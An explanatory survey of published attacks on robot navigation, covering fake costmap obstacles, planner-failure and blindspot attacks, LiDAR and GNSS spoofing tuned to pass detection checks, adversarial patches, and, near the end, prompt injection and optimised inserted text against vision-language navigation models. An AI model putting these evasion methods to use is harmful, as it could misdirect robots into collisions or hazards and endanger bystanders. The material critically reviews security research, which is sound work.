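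The obstacle existed only in the costmap, and a real crate could cause a longer or shorter delay. A false entry reaches the planner at once, wherever the robot is. If it appears when the delivery robot is 3 metres into the corridor, the robot turns round there and loses 15 + 6 = 21 seconds. A real crate 15 metres along, which the robot detects after travelling 13 metres, delays the robot by 15 + 26 = 41 seconds. The robot's own laser readings would also erase a false obstacle from a costmap like Nav2's unless the malicious program kept writing it back, though someone may push a real crate aside.

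The search does not account for late discovery, because it measures every candidate route from the start, as if the robot had detected the obstacle before leaving. In the corridor example, every position along the corridor gives the same 35-metre route. The published procedure keeps the first of equal candidates, which would be the one nearest the post room, where late discovery adds the least distance. A search that added the distance already driven to the distance still to go would find more harmful positions.

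The real robot also had unusually good information about its position, from an external tracking system that updated 960 times a second. This sensibly isolates the effect on the planner, but it leaves out the errors that a robot in an office building would also have. There was also no comparison with an obstacle placed at random on the route, so it is hard to tell how much of the 36% comes from the calculation and how much from having any obstacle in the way.

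### No route, or a route through something solid

*Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks through the physical environment that do more than delay a robot. A planner-failure attack rearranges the surroundings so that the planner finds no path. A blindspot attack exploits gaps in what the sensors can see, so the planner returns a path that looks free of collisions but passes through a hidden obstacle. (The London paper describes this work but lists it under another paper's title.)

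The delivery robot would be vulnerable to both attacks. If one crate blocks the corridor and another blocks the back route, A* finds no path, so the robot tries its recovery behaviours and finally waits for help. The blindspot attack works against a robot whose LiDAR scans at a single height. A pallet below the beam or a shelf that juts out above it doesn't appear in the costmap, so A* correctly plans a route through space the costmap marks as free. The blindspot attack is more dangerous than planner failure for the robot and anyone nearby, because the robot keeps driving instead of stopping.

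According to the research group's page at King's College London, attacks that changed the surroundings only subtly made the planner fail 95% of the time and collide 90% of the time on problems from an existing benchmark generator.

The 95% figure depends heavily on the task. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the planner-failure attack as a baseline for a new attack on robot arms. They object that the older attack has to query the victim's planner repeatedly while choosing obstacle positions, which few attackers could do. It also counts a plan as failed if the arm misses one exact pose, although an arm can usually grasp an object from many poses. They therefore counted a plan as successful if it brought the arm anywhere inside a suitable region.

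The simulated arm had seven joints and worked in three tabletop scenes. Three planners each had 5 seconds per attempt, and every result is an average over 500 runs. The obstacles were cubes with 5-centimetre sides. With five cubes placed at random, the planners still succeeded in 73% to 99% of runs, depending on the scene and the planner. They succeeded in 40% to 75% of runs when the older attack placed the cubes, and in none when the new attack did.

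The new method chooses where to place obstacles without using the planner. It samples 15,000 collision-free postures of the arm and adds up how often the arm occupies each small volume of space, giving more weight to postures with plenty of room. It then places cubes one at a time, each where it covers the most weight not already covered, and at least 10 centimetres from the start and the goal. The attacker needs to know the shape of the arm and see the scene. The sampling took about 21 minutes and is done once for each type of arm. Choosing positions for a new task then took 1.3 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes per task for the older attack.

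The random cubes provide the control that the A* experiment lacked. On average, Tang and colleagues' attack needed 4 to 5 cubes to bring the success rate down to zero, while the older attack needed 9 to 18 and random placement needed 39 to 93. Calculation matters most when obstacles are small and space is open, since anyone can see where to put a crate in a corridor with only one way round.

A success rate of zero does not prove that the cubes closed every path. Unlike A*, the planners in these tests build paths from random samples and stop when their time runs out, so they may have missed a narrow gap that they would have found in a minute. This may make no practical difference for a robot with work to do, but it means that part of the effect depends on the time limit.

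The researchers also fixed boxes in front of a real arm, which used a depth camera to model the scene. With one box, the arm took a tighter path. With three or five, its planner found no path in time and the arm stopped safely. Unlike the London obstacles, these were real objects, but Tang and colleagues do not report the number of trials. An arm bolted to a table also cannot take another corridor as a delivery robot might, so we can infer little about delivery robots from the percentages. The idea of blocking the space that many possible paths share still applies to them, and in a building that space is usually a doorway.

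In simulation, the cubes also worked against two learned controllers, OpenVLA and π0.5. Both are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Three of these cubes reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 14.2%, compared with 43.6% and 58.4% with three random cubes. The classical planners typically reported that they had found no path, while the learned models often slowed down near an obstacle, drifted into contact with it and then oscillated or jammed.

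### Spoiling the planner's arithmetic

Some planners, especially for drones, do not search a grid for the final path. They start from a rough trajectory and adjust it repeatedly to lower a cost. In simplified form, they look for the trajectory x that minimises

w_d · J_d(x) + w_c · J_c(x, a).

J_d is high for jerky motion, and J_c is high for trajectories that come close to obstacles. The two weights set the balance between them, and a holds the obstacles' positions. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* that anyone who controls an obstacle controls part of a. A hostile robot therefore only has to move to change the function that its victim is trying to minimise.

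Some cost functions are much harder to minimise than others. A cost function can be pictured as a landscape in which the planner steps downhill. In a round bowl, every step leads towards the bottom, but in a long, narrow valley, most of the slope points across the valley and very little of it along the floor. The condition number κ measures this as the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest (formally, of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Gradient descent, the simplest method, must take steps short enough not to overshoot across the valley. With a step size of one over the largest curvature, each step multiplies the error along the floor by 1 − 1/κ. Halving that error takes about 7 steps at κ = 10 and about 693 at κ = 1,000. A robot that must replan several times a second may not have time for that many steps.

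An attacker can't see the victim's cost function, so Vemprala and Kapoor replaced the condition number with the angle by which the victim swerves, which is visible from outside. A large swerve suggests that the planner is sensitive to small changes. They first modelled this response statistically and searched the model for the attacker position that was worst for the victim. Because that was slow, they then used a shortcut that gave similar results, in which the attacking robot moves to the side the victim is turning towards. If the victim swerves right to avoid a pillar, the attacker moves to its right.

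The table shows the results of testing the shortcut in simulation on two open-source drone planners, Loco and Fast, with 100 trials per setting in a map dense with obstacles. The "conservative" setting puts more weight on avoiding collisions. The solver is the program that does the minimising.

| Planner and solver | Setting | Reached goal, no attacker | Reached goal, attacker present | Hit a map obstacle, attacker present |
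|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% |
| Loco, BFGS | Conservative | 99% | 53% | 45% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Conservative | 100% | 52% | 46% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Conservative | 100% | 44% | 48% |

The victims mostly hit walls and pillars that were already on their maps, and rarely hit the attacker, which kept its distance. On a second map with fewer obstacles, collisions were rare, but the solvers still needed more steps than usual. In open space, a planner can follow a poor trajectory without hitting anything, much as A* can take a detour when there is a second corridor.

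When the second robot moved in a random straight line, the victim reached its goal in 90% of 100 trials, so the presence of another robot alone does not explain the collapse. This comparison somewhat favors the attack, because a robot moving in a random straight line soon leaves the area. A robot that stayed close without any calculation would be a better control. Vemprala and Kapoor partly address this by varying the attacker's distance, and they found that the number of solver steps stayed about the same. But they used only 10 trials for this check, and the number of steps does not measure how often the victim collides.

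It is also unclear how much of the damage the condition number explains. The solvers in the table estimate the curvature as they go and cope with narrow valleys better than gradient descent does. The condition number did rise sharply at times during attacks on Loco. But in the dense map, Vemprala and Kapoor also blame local minima, where every small adjustment to the trajectory raises the cost although a much better trajectory exists elsewhere. A victim caught between a pillar and a hostile robot is in this position.

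Two features of the simulation favour the attacker. First, both robots know the whole map and each other's exact state, although the attack is "black-box" with respect to the planner. Second, the victim follows each new trajectory, even a bad one. A real robot with a separate collision check might stop instead, in which case the attack would block it without damaging it.

### Herding a robot into a trap

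An attacker that can make a robot swerve may also be able to choose where it goes. In *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019), one simulated robot repeatedly got in another's way until the victim reached a place the attacker had chosen, such as a pothole, a cage or an area without radio contact.

The attacker starts with no knowledge of the victim's software. It approaches from the front until the victim first turns, which shows how far ahead the victim detects obstacles, and repeats this from both sides to find the angle over which it detects them. Between encounters the victim heads straight for its goal, so its tracks, when extended, cross near the goal, and three tracks give a usable estimate of the goal's position. The attacker then moves to random positions within the detection area and records how the victim responds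 to each. It uses a standard regression method on these records to predict the victim's next movement.

During the attack itself, the hostile robot samples positions it could reach next, predicts the victim's response to each, and moves to the one that brings the victim closest to the trap. It must stay near enough for the victim to react but far enough away to avoid a collision. In a cruder version, the attacker kept steering the victim in one direction, but it lost control of the victim's movement as prediction errors accumulated.

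Li and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of obstacle avoidance: the dynamic window approach, which scores short arcs the robot could follow, and a method that models the goal as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it. Against a victim using the dynamic window approach, the attacker steered it to one trap in 89 control steps and 5.52 metres of travel, and to a more distant trap in 296 steps and 18.35 metres. In a stealthier version, the attacker stands still whenever the victim is drifting toward the trap on its own, which makes the attacker look more like an ordinary obstacle. The victim then took 169 steps and 6.56 metres to reach the first trap. The two runs to that trap are not a clean comparison, because the paper's text and caption give different robot types for the stealthier run.

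An attacker cannot herd a car-like robot into every trap. The robot turns away from the attacker and back towards its goal, so the attacker has to stay on one side of the robot's path, with the trap and the goal on the other. This limit does not apply to robots that can move sideways, according to Li and colleagues, but herding them takes a much more agile attacker.

This is thin evidence about real robots. The attacker is faster than the victim and observes it without error, the victim has no countermeasures, and the paper reports individual runs but no success rate over many trials. The attacker must also approach the victim repeatedly during the learning phase without an operator noticing, though it could spread these approaches over weeks if the victim drives the same delivery route every day. *White box and black box adversarial attacks to obstacle avoidance* (2023) covers a related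 case, in which a hostile robot disturbs the sensor readings of another robot on its way to a goal.

### False positions in a group of robots

Robots that share a space need to know where their neighbours are to avoid collisions. ORCA, a common method, gives each robot half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. Each robot uses its neighbours' positions and velocities to calculate which velocities would be safe for the next few seconds if the others also did their half, then takes the safe velocity closest to its preferred velocity. GLAS, a newer method, uses a neural network trained on a central planner's solutions. Neither method protects a robot whose data about a neighbour's position is wrong.

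Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, built a tool called Raven that looks for the most damaging false data. A simple plausibility check would catch a large error, such as a neighbour reported ten metres from its true place, so Raven keeps each false value within the sensor's normal noise and consistent with the values before and after it. It also tries to use as few false values as possible. The user states the aim of the attack, such as herding, in a formal language for describing events over time, and an optimiser searches for data that achieve it.

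A single false value was enough to push robots off course or make them collide in tests on a numerical simulator, a more detailed simulator and small Crazyflie drones. The researchers traced these failures to five design flaws in the two methods.

An error no larger than the noise these robots meet all the time can do this if it comes at the right moment. When two robots approach each other almost head-on, a few centimetres decide whether they pass on the left or on the right. Random noise seldom pushes in the wrong direction at exactly that moment, but an attacker can wait for it to arrive.

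## How can a robot be misled about where it is?

A delivery robot has to work out its position from its own sensors, unlike the walking robot in the trials by Szvoren and colleagues. If its estimate is off by a metre, the robot will be a metre off its route, even if the route itself is sound.

### How false points pull the estimate

Scan matching looks for the turn R and the shift t that best lay a new scan over an earlier scan or a map. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, give the usual least-squares form, in which the program minimises

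E(R, t) = Σ wᵢ · ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖².

Here pᵢ is a point in the new scan, qᵢ is the point the program has paired it with, and wᵢ is the program's confidence in the pair. Because the distances are squared, a pair 0.4 metres apart counts 16 times as much as a pair 0.1 metres apart.

Suppose the delivery robot drives down a corridor at 1 metre per second and takes ten scans a second, so it moves 0.1 metres between scans. Each scan has 200 points on the side walls and 10 on the end wall. Like many programs, the robot's software measures the distance from each point to the matching surface rather than to a single matching point. The side-wall points therefore determine the robot's sideways position, but only the end-wall points determine how far it has moved forward. If all points have equal weight and the heading is known, the software chooses the forward shift t that minimises the sum of squared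 distances to the end wall, 10(t − 0.1)², and correctly gets t = 0.1 metres.

An attacker now adds 10 false points, which look like a wall that has come 0.5 metres closer since the last scan. The program minimises

10(t − 0.1)² + 10(t − 0.5)²,

and the minimum lies halfway between the two, at t = 0.3 metres. The estimate is 0.2 metres too far forward after one scan and a metre too far after five, which takes half a second. The 200 points on the side walls make no difference. False points that moved at random would mostly cancel out, but these all pull the same way.

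In a furnished hall with 190 real points on surfaces ahead of the robot, the same 10 false points would give t = (190 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.12 metres. The error per scan falls from 0.2 metres to 0.02.

Builders expect some pairs to be wrong, because people walk past and objects come into view, so they set a maximum correspondence distance, beyond which the program discards a pair. With a limit of 1 metre, the program ignores a false wall that jumps 5 metres between scans. It keeps a false wall that shifts by 0.5 metres, because a real wall would appear to shift the same way if the robot moved 0.5 metres towards it between scans. A much tighter limit could discard real points when the robot turns. A 3-degree turn between scans shifts a point 20 metres away by about a metre, so the program would discard that point unless it had already used other sensors to correct for the turn.

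Whether the error lasts depends on what the program compares the scan with. If it uses only recent scans, the error stays in the estimate and the next false shift adds to it. If it uses a stored map, matching the real walls to the map keeps moving the estimate back toward the robot's true position.

### Laser spoofing in open places

In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker aims a laser at the sensor and fires pulses that the sensor records as reflections of its own. An injection attack adds false points, which can form a wall across the road, for instance. A removal attack overwrites real points with noise. Either can affect about 80 degrees of the sensor's view.

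Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, worked out where along a route a single spoofer would do the most harm. Their score starts from the curvature of the scan-matching objective, which is the matrix

H = Σ Jᵢᵀ Jᵢ,

where Jᵢ describes how the error of point i changes when the estimated position changes. The smallest eigenvalue of H belongs to the direction in which the scan fixes the position least firmly. In the corridor example, H has the value 10 for forward motion and 200 for sideways motion, so the weak direction is forward. Points on the end wall get a high score because they are the only ones that hold the estimate in that direction. A place is vulnerable if such points lie close together, within the angle that one spoofer can cover. Open areas with a few objects on one side fit this description, while a street with buildings all round does not.

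In simulation, removal attacks in the less vulnerable places caused average errors of about 0.1 to 0.5 metres. In the most vulnerable places, the averages ranged from 1.3 to 8.8 metres, depending on the program and the type of removal. For some of these combinations the standard deviation exceeded the average, so a high score does not guarantee a large error. Nagata and colleagues describe errors as low below a certain score, but in one case, injection against the program KISS-ICP caused an error of 7.7 metres in the band just below it.

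The spoofer's position matters as much as the choice of road. In the removal attack, spoofers at 200 random positions caused an average error of 1.1 metres, and spoofers at the ten highest-scoring points on the route caused only 0.4 metres. The researchers' full method, which traces the critical objects from many points on the route and puts the spoofer near them, reached 14.1 metres.

They then tested the attack outdoors on a ground vehicle. They limited its LiDAR to 50 metres so that its vulnerability would vary along the course. This limit also kept the vehicle from using distant landmarks. The table gives the errors for three localisation programs.

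| Program | Removal | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.38 m | 4.78 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.13 m | 4.08 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.22 m | 2.78 m |

The abstract's claim that all three programs had errors of more than 4.2 metres holds only for removal. Injection was stronger in simulation, but the real equipment could fill only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. hdl_localization, the only one of the three programs that uses a stored map, had the smallest errors. This would be expected if real walls help correct the position estimate, though results from a single course cannot establish that.

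The attacker has to know the route and recognise the type of LiDAR, but doesn't need to know the software. The victim used only LiDAR, and Nagata and colleagues suggested adding inertial sensors as a remedy.

### Laser spoofing in built-up places

A year later, inertial sensors were no longer enough to protect against the attack described in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, March 2026). Earlier attacks had injected a false curved wall around the sensor, whose points pull the position estimate in many directions at once. The new attack injects a flat wall or a corner, so that the pulls add up. It also moves the false wall slightly towards or away from the robot at each scan.

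The movement has to stay within the maximum correspondence distance, the limit beyond which pairs are discarded as bad matches. In a simulation with a limit of 1 metre, the error was largest when the wall moved 0.98 metres between scans. Halving the limit also halved the most harmful movement, to 0.49 metres. The limit therefore determines the wall speed that causes the most error.

The main simulation used three courses from a public dataset recorded on a university campus, with 100 spoofer positions on each. It tested three SLAM systems: KISS-ICP, which uses only LiDAR, and FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, which combine LiDAR with inertial measurements. (The paper's introduction mentions four.) An attack counted as successful if the absolute pose error, the distance between the estimated and the true position, reached 3 metres. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of cases on average and a stationary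 curved wall in 22.8%. In a smaller test at six positions, the flat and corner-shaped walls remained effective with about half the angular width the curved wall needed.

The real trial used data recorded by a LiDAR and an inertial sensor as they moved through an indoor space with plenty of features while a spoofer was active. The estimated position was not used to steer anything. The attack's success rate was close to 100% for all three systems, based on running each recording through the software 100 times with different random starting values. These runs show that the software fails consistently on the same corrupted data, but they are not equivalent to 100 separate attacks.

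The attacker must know the route and the LiDAR's exact scan pattern, because each false pulse has to arrive at the right moment. The researchers expect the attack to work less well against newer LiDARs, which vary their timing or mark their pulses to reject foreign ones. They also propose a defence, ISD-SLAM, which switches to inertial navigation when the LiDAR and inertial estimates disagree.

### Mirrors and dark cloth

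A mirror avoids the timing problem, because the light that comes back from it is the LiDAR's own. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, also from March, placed a large flat mirror beside the route and swung it from side to side. The LiDAR then registers reflected objects as ghost points behind the mirror. When the mirror turns by an angle Δθ, a ghost at distance r moves by

2r · sin(Δθ).

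A turn of half a degree moves a ghost that is 20 metres away by 0.35 metres. As with the false wall, the attacker can keep each shift small enough for the scan-matching program to accept it.

In simulation, with the mirror in the best position for the attacker, 1.5 metres from the route, the mean error was 3.31 metres for KISS-ICP, 2.29 for FAST-LIO2 and 2.90 for GLIM. The error was 0.43 to 0.55 metres with mirrors at random positions equally close to the route, and 0.06 to 0.21 metres without a mirror. Nearly all the harm came from the ghost points, which caused errors of 2.24 to 3.26 metres on their own, while blocking the view behind the mirror caused errors of at most 0.24 metres.

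The outdoor test used an electric wheelchair carrying a Hesai AT128, a modern car LiDAR that rejects pulses other than its own. The errors were 6.03 metres for KISS-ICP, 3.46 for FAST-LIO2 and 4.77 for GLIM. They were larger than in simulation, probably in part because the AT128 has a narrower field of view, so the mirror fills a larger share of it.

The attacker only needs to know the route. A mirror half a metre from the best position still works better than one placed at random, but careful placement gives little advantage beyond about 3 metres from the route. Wind made the motorised mirror unreliable outdoors, so a person swung a full-length mirror by hand, which would be easy to notice beside a pavement. Indoors there is no wind and mirrors are ordinary furniture, but the researchers did not test an indoor route with a real robot.

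Dark cloth hides real surfaces from LiDAR. Lao and colleagues covered roadside objects with a fabric that absorbs more than 95% of the LiDAR's infrared light. They chose the objects the localisation software relied on most, so an attacker needs a copy of that software and must know the route.

Hiding these objects made GeoTransformer, a learned program for matching scans, less accurate. On a public driving dataset, the share of scan pairs it aligned correctly fell from 94.4% to as little as 78.9%. In a road test, covering one region raised its error between two scans from 0.13 to 5.95 metres, and it estimated that the vehicle had hardly moved. The road-test figure is a worst case, because the researchers chose a moment when covering a small area would cause a large failure. They also assumed that satellite positioning was unavailable.

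Lao and colleagues report that driving platforms do not yet use learned matching of this kind for localisation, so they also tested Autoware, an open-source driving platform that uses a classical method and takes its starting estimate from satellite and inertial data. When they deleted six regions from its scans at a crossroads, the error was 0.28 metres at one point and 0.5 metres at a later one. The estimate returned to normal after the vehicle left the area. These errors are much smaller than those in the road test, which suggests that the other sensors help, although the two tests used different software.

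### False scans over the network

An attacker on the same wireless network can replace a robot's LiDAR scans without changing anything in the room. *LiDAR Spoofing for Compromising SLAM on ROS2 Using Statistical Beam Adjustment* (Schaefer, Lam and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a TurtleBot 3 running SLAM Toolbox on ROS 2. The attack, called PULSER, monitors the robot's LiDAR messages, estimates their normal timing and spread, and sends altered scans that match both. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the robot's configuration, but the attack works only if the robot accepts messages without authentication.

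One alteration shortens every distance in the scan by the same proportion. If every reading is 5% too short, a robot that drives 1 metre towards a wall measures only 0.95 metres of progress. No single reading looks wrong, and the scans are consistent with one another. Wheel odometry would show the full metre, but SLAM Toolbox uses odometry only as a first guess, which it then corrects using the scan.

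The abstract reports a position drift of 2–5% and map errors of 5 to 10 metres, but the paper has no table of either. Uniform shortening could explain the drift but not, by itself, the map errors in a small building, since 5% of a 20-metre corridor is only 1 metre. The paper calls the changes to individual beams subtle, yet the four beams it lists fell from about 3.2 metres to between 0.6 and 0.7 metres.

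PULSER can also add a false wall. In simulation, the planner treated the wall as real and computed a route around it. This clearly affects navigation, but through a false obstacle rather than a false position.

ROS 2's own security features should block the attack, but Schaefer and colleagues could not test this because switching the features on delayed messages so much that SLAM Toolbox stopped working.

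Robots that find their position by comparing camera images with stored ones are vulnerable to a similar digital attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026), researchers added calculated disturbances inside the software of a robot driving outdoors. Its position error, measured against GPS, increased on the six test routes. This attack requires access to the robot's computer.

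### Satellite positioning and combined sensors

Outdoor robots often find their position with a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS. The signals are weak when they reach the ground, and an ordinary civilian receiver cannot reliably check who sent them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attackers who record real signals and resend them with a delay from those who generate counterfeit ones. In a carry-off attack, the counterfeit signals first line up with the real ones and then grow stronger until the receiver follows them. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) cites a standard catalogue of attack patterns that rates carry-off attacks as highly unlikely, because they require skill and equipment, but potentially severe.

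*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) uses data from Jammertest 2024, a trial in a Norwegian village where researchers tested receivers against live spoofed signals, including false position jumps and simulated drives. In the study, a position counts as spoofed only when it is more than 10 metres from the true one, enough to put a delivery robot on the other side of the street.

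*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists four aims an attacker might have in falsifying a robot's position, which are to make it drift gradually off course, overshoot a waypoint, take a wrong turn or falsely register that it has arrived. A thief could use a false arrival to make a robot stop, and perhaps unlock, in the wrong place. The same survey cites an attack that forced vehicles off the road in 82% of attempts and worked best during acceleration and fast driving. The attack may therefore be less effective against a robot at walking pace.

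Most vehicles combine satellite positions with inertial measurements, often in an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the vehicle's motion, compares it with the satellite position and moves the estimate part of the way towards the latter. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, describe the usual check. The software calculates

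T = (measured position − predicted position)² / (S · G²),

where S is the expected variance of the difference and G is a tolerance that the builder sets. It treats the measurement as abnormal if T exceeds 1.

With S = 1 square metre and G = 3, a sudden jump of 10 metres gives T = 11, and the software rejects it. An offset of 1 metre gives T = 0.11 and passes. If the filter then moves its estimate 20% of the way towards the false position, the next prediction is off by 0.2 metres, and the attacker can shift the false position by another 0.2 metres without raising T. The check has the same weakness as scan matching, because it compares each step with an estimate that earlier false steps have already moved.

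The attacker still has to guess what the filter predicts. Jung and Yoon do this by attaching a device with its own inertial sensor to the vehicle, so that it measures the same motion. In experiments with PX4, a widely used autopilot, they showed that false values could pass the check, and they measured the effect on the internal estimate and on detection. An attacker who can attach a device to a delivery robot unnoticed may have easier ways to stop or rob it, but the device could stay there for many trips.

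*Drift with Devil* (2020) introduced FusionRipper, an attack carried out from outside the vehicle. According to *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), the attacker first applies a small constant offset, waits for the vehicle to start deviating, and then increases the offset exponentially. On six recordings from real vehicles, attacks that could last two minutes shifted the position estimate far enough sideways to leave the road in at least 97% of cases and to enter the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These rates assume that the attacker has found settings that suit the recording. They changed by less than 4% when the researchers accounted for how the vehicle's control system responds to the false position.

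A robot that relies only on satellite positioning may have no way to notice that its readings are false. *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks* (Liu, Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2019) considers an attacker who sends the robot false driving commands and also controls its satellite readings. If the robot should be at pₙ but is really at p, the attacker adds pₙ − p to the reading, and the robot appears to be on course.

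A second sensor that measures the distance to a fixed radio station limits where an attacker can move the robot without being detected. If the robot should be 10 metres east of the station, the attacker can move it to a point 8 metres east and 6 metres north, which is also 10 metres away, but not to a point 12 metres away. Liu and colleagues show that on some paths the attacker cannot divert the robot at all without being detected. Such paths do not exist between every pair of places, and the results are mathematical and numerical, without tests on a real robot. The attacker must know the robot's dynamics and planned path in advance.

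### From a wrong position to a wrong movement

A robot's controller steers by the robot's estimated position. If the estimate drifts a metre to the left of the route, the controller steers right until the estimate is back on the route, which leaves the robot a metre too far to the right. An error in the estimate should therefore produce an equal and opposite error on the ground. But as the robot moves off its route, its sensors pick up a different scene, and recorded sensor data cannot show how the estimate would respond.

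| Attack | Needed in advance | Wrong movement shown? |
|---|---|---|
| SLAMSpoof | Route, type of LiDAR | No, only estimated paths |
| D-SLAMSpoof | Route, scan pattern of the LiDAR | No, the trial processed recorded data |
| MirrorDrift | Route | No, only estimated paths |
| DisorientLiDAR | Route, copy of the localisation software | No, only estimated paths |
| PULSER | Access to the robot's network | Only a new planned route round a false wall, in simulation |
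| FusionRipper | A way to track the vehicle, suitable attack settings | In calculations that include the control response |
| Attack by Liu and colleagues | Robot's dynamics and planned path | In numerical studies, with false driving commands |

The SLAMSpoof, D-SLAMSpoof and MirrorDrift papers compare their results with thresholds from an earlier study of lane-keeping systems. A car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres sideways on a local road and 0.74 metres on a motorway. The smallest average error in the real SLAMSpoof trial, 2.78 metres, is more than nine times the lower threshold and nearly four times the higher one. Autoware's errors of 0.28 and 0.5 metres are much closer to the thresholds.

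The comparison is not quite fair, because the thresholds concern only sideways drift. The SLAMSpoof trial measured the distance to the nearest point on the undisturbed path, which is close to sideways drift. The other two papers used absolute pose error, which also includes errors along the road. A car that is 3 metres behind its estimated position is still in its lane, although it may stop in the wrong place at a junction.

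For the delivery robot in its office building, the right threshold depends on the place. A robot 0.5 metres wide has 0.2 metres to spare on each side of a 0.9-metre doorway, less than a car has on a local road. Unlike a lane line, a door frame is solid and the LiDAR can detect it. If the robot's position estimate is off by 0.5 metres sideways, the costmap contains both the real frame from the sensor and the mapped frame half a metre to one side. Only 0.4 metres of the opening remain free, so the planner finds no way through and the robot probably stops, unless the attack has also removed the frame from the scan.

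The danger is greater where only the map protects the robot. A LiDAR that scans horizontally detects nothing at the top of a descending staircase, so the operator marks the stairs as a forbidden zone on the map. If the robot's position estimate is off by a metre, so is the zone, and the robot may drive over the edge. A half-metre margin around the stairs would not cover any of the errors in the real SLAMSpoof and MirrorDrift trials.

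It is uncertain whether those errors would be as large for this robot, because it uses AMCL with a stored map and none of the three systems in the D-SLAMSpoof and MirrorDrift experiments had one. False points would keep AMCL's estimate wrong only if they fit the map better from a wrong position than the real walls fit it from the true one. This is easiest in a building with many identical corridors.

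## What changes when a robot steers by images and written signs?

A sheet of paper on a corridor wall makes no difference to the delivery robot, because its LiDAR measures only the distance to the paper. Other robots steer by camera images, using neural networks trained on examples. Some of these networks can interpret text, so the words on the paper can affect the robot's steering more than the paper's position does.

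### From pixels to movement

A learned navigation policy is a neural network that takes in a camera image and returns a score for each possible movement, such as forward, left or right. The network multiplies the image's brightness values by numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this over many layers. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the movement with the highest score usually leads to the goal, without anyone specifying which pixels should matter.

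This lets an attacker combine many small changes into a large one. With a single layer, the score for turning left would be

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is a brightness value and wᵢ is its weight. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε · Σ |wᵢ|.

A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, changing each value by 1% of the brightness range in the direction that raises the score adds about 1.5 to it, which may be enough to change the robot's movement. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. For a network with many layers, an attacker who has a copy can calculate the best direction to change each pixel, make a small change, and repeat.

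A vision-language model takes in text as well as images. It cuts the image into small squares and the operator's instruction into short pieces called tokens, turns all of them into lists of numbers, and processes them together. It produces an answer one token at a time. The answer might be one of a few permitted actions, such as "turn left" or "stop", or a longer plan. An ordinary program then converts the answer into movement.

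In A*, the goal and the costmap are separate. A crate can change the cost of a cell, but it can't change the goal or the rule for choosing a route. A learned policy lacks this separation, so any pixel can shift any score. In a vision-language model, words on a wall can influence the answer in the same way as the operator's words. Developers can mark the operator's words and train the model to give them priority, which makes the model more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. Prompt injection exploits this by getting a language model to treat outside text as an instruction. In physical prompt injection, that text is in the robot's view.

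### Patches that hide an object

In 2024, research on attacking camera-steered robots still concentrated on visual patterns. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial patches, patterns designed to make a network misread an image. Their simulated robot searched homes for an object, such as a television or a chair, and recognised it with a network called Mask R-CNN. They put a patch on the object to stop the network recognising it.

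A patch that works from the front may fail from the side. The researchers therefore rendered the object from all around, kept the views in which the network recognised it confidently, and adjusted the patch's colours to increase the network's error across those views. They then adjusted the patch's transparency to make it less noticeable. To use this method, an attacker would need a copy of the network and a three-dimensional model of the scene.

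Across six kinds of object, the patches reduced the average success rate from 94.85% to 72.46%. The rate fell from 100% to 60% for televisions and did not change for beds. The paper describes 100 trials per object, but some of its rates are impossible with 100 trials. For example, 93.75% is 15 out of 16, and several other rates fit samples of 14 to 17. With samples that small, the fall for toilets from 81.25% to 56.25% would mean four fewer successes.

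In a separate test, Mask R-CNN missed a patched television in 98.35% of views, but the robot still reached the television in 60% of trials. A moving robot sees an object from many views, and a single correct recognition may be enough to guide it there.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, later applied similar pixel calculations to vision-language models. With full access to Qwen2.5-VL, they added faint noise that made an image-editing program follow the attacker's goal in up to 94% of cases. When they transferred the noise to other models, it worked in at most 14% of cases with InternVL3 and about 1% with GPT-4o. Such noise exploits the weights of one network, whereas a written sign can work on many networks because they have learned to read the same words.

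### Text in a navigation program's input

An attacker who can reach the robot's data can insert text directly instead of printing a sign. In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the input of two navigation programs: NavGPT, which follows written directions through indoor scenes, and one that steered a drone outdoors. The paper reports no trial with a real robot.

PINA improves the inserted text by trial and error. It runs each version on a copy of a navigation system and scores the damage to the route. It also uses a smaller language model to measure how far the text shifts the probabilities of the next token. For one position in the answer, this shift is

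D = Σ P_attack(v) · ln(P_attack(v) / P_original(v)),

where the sum covers every possible token v. If the text changes the probabilities of "left" and "right" from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, D is about 1.76. If it changes nothing, D is zero. PINA uses both scores to rewrite the text and then tries again.

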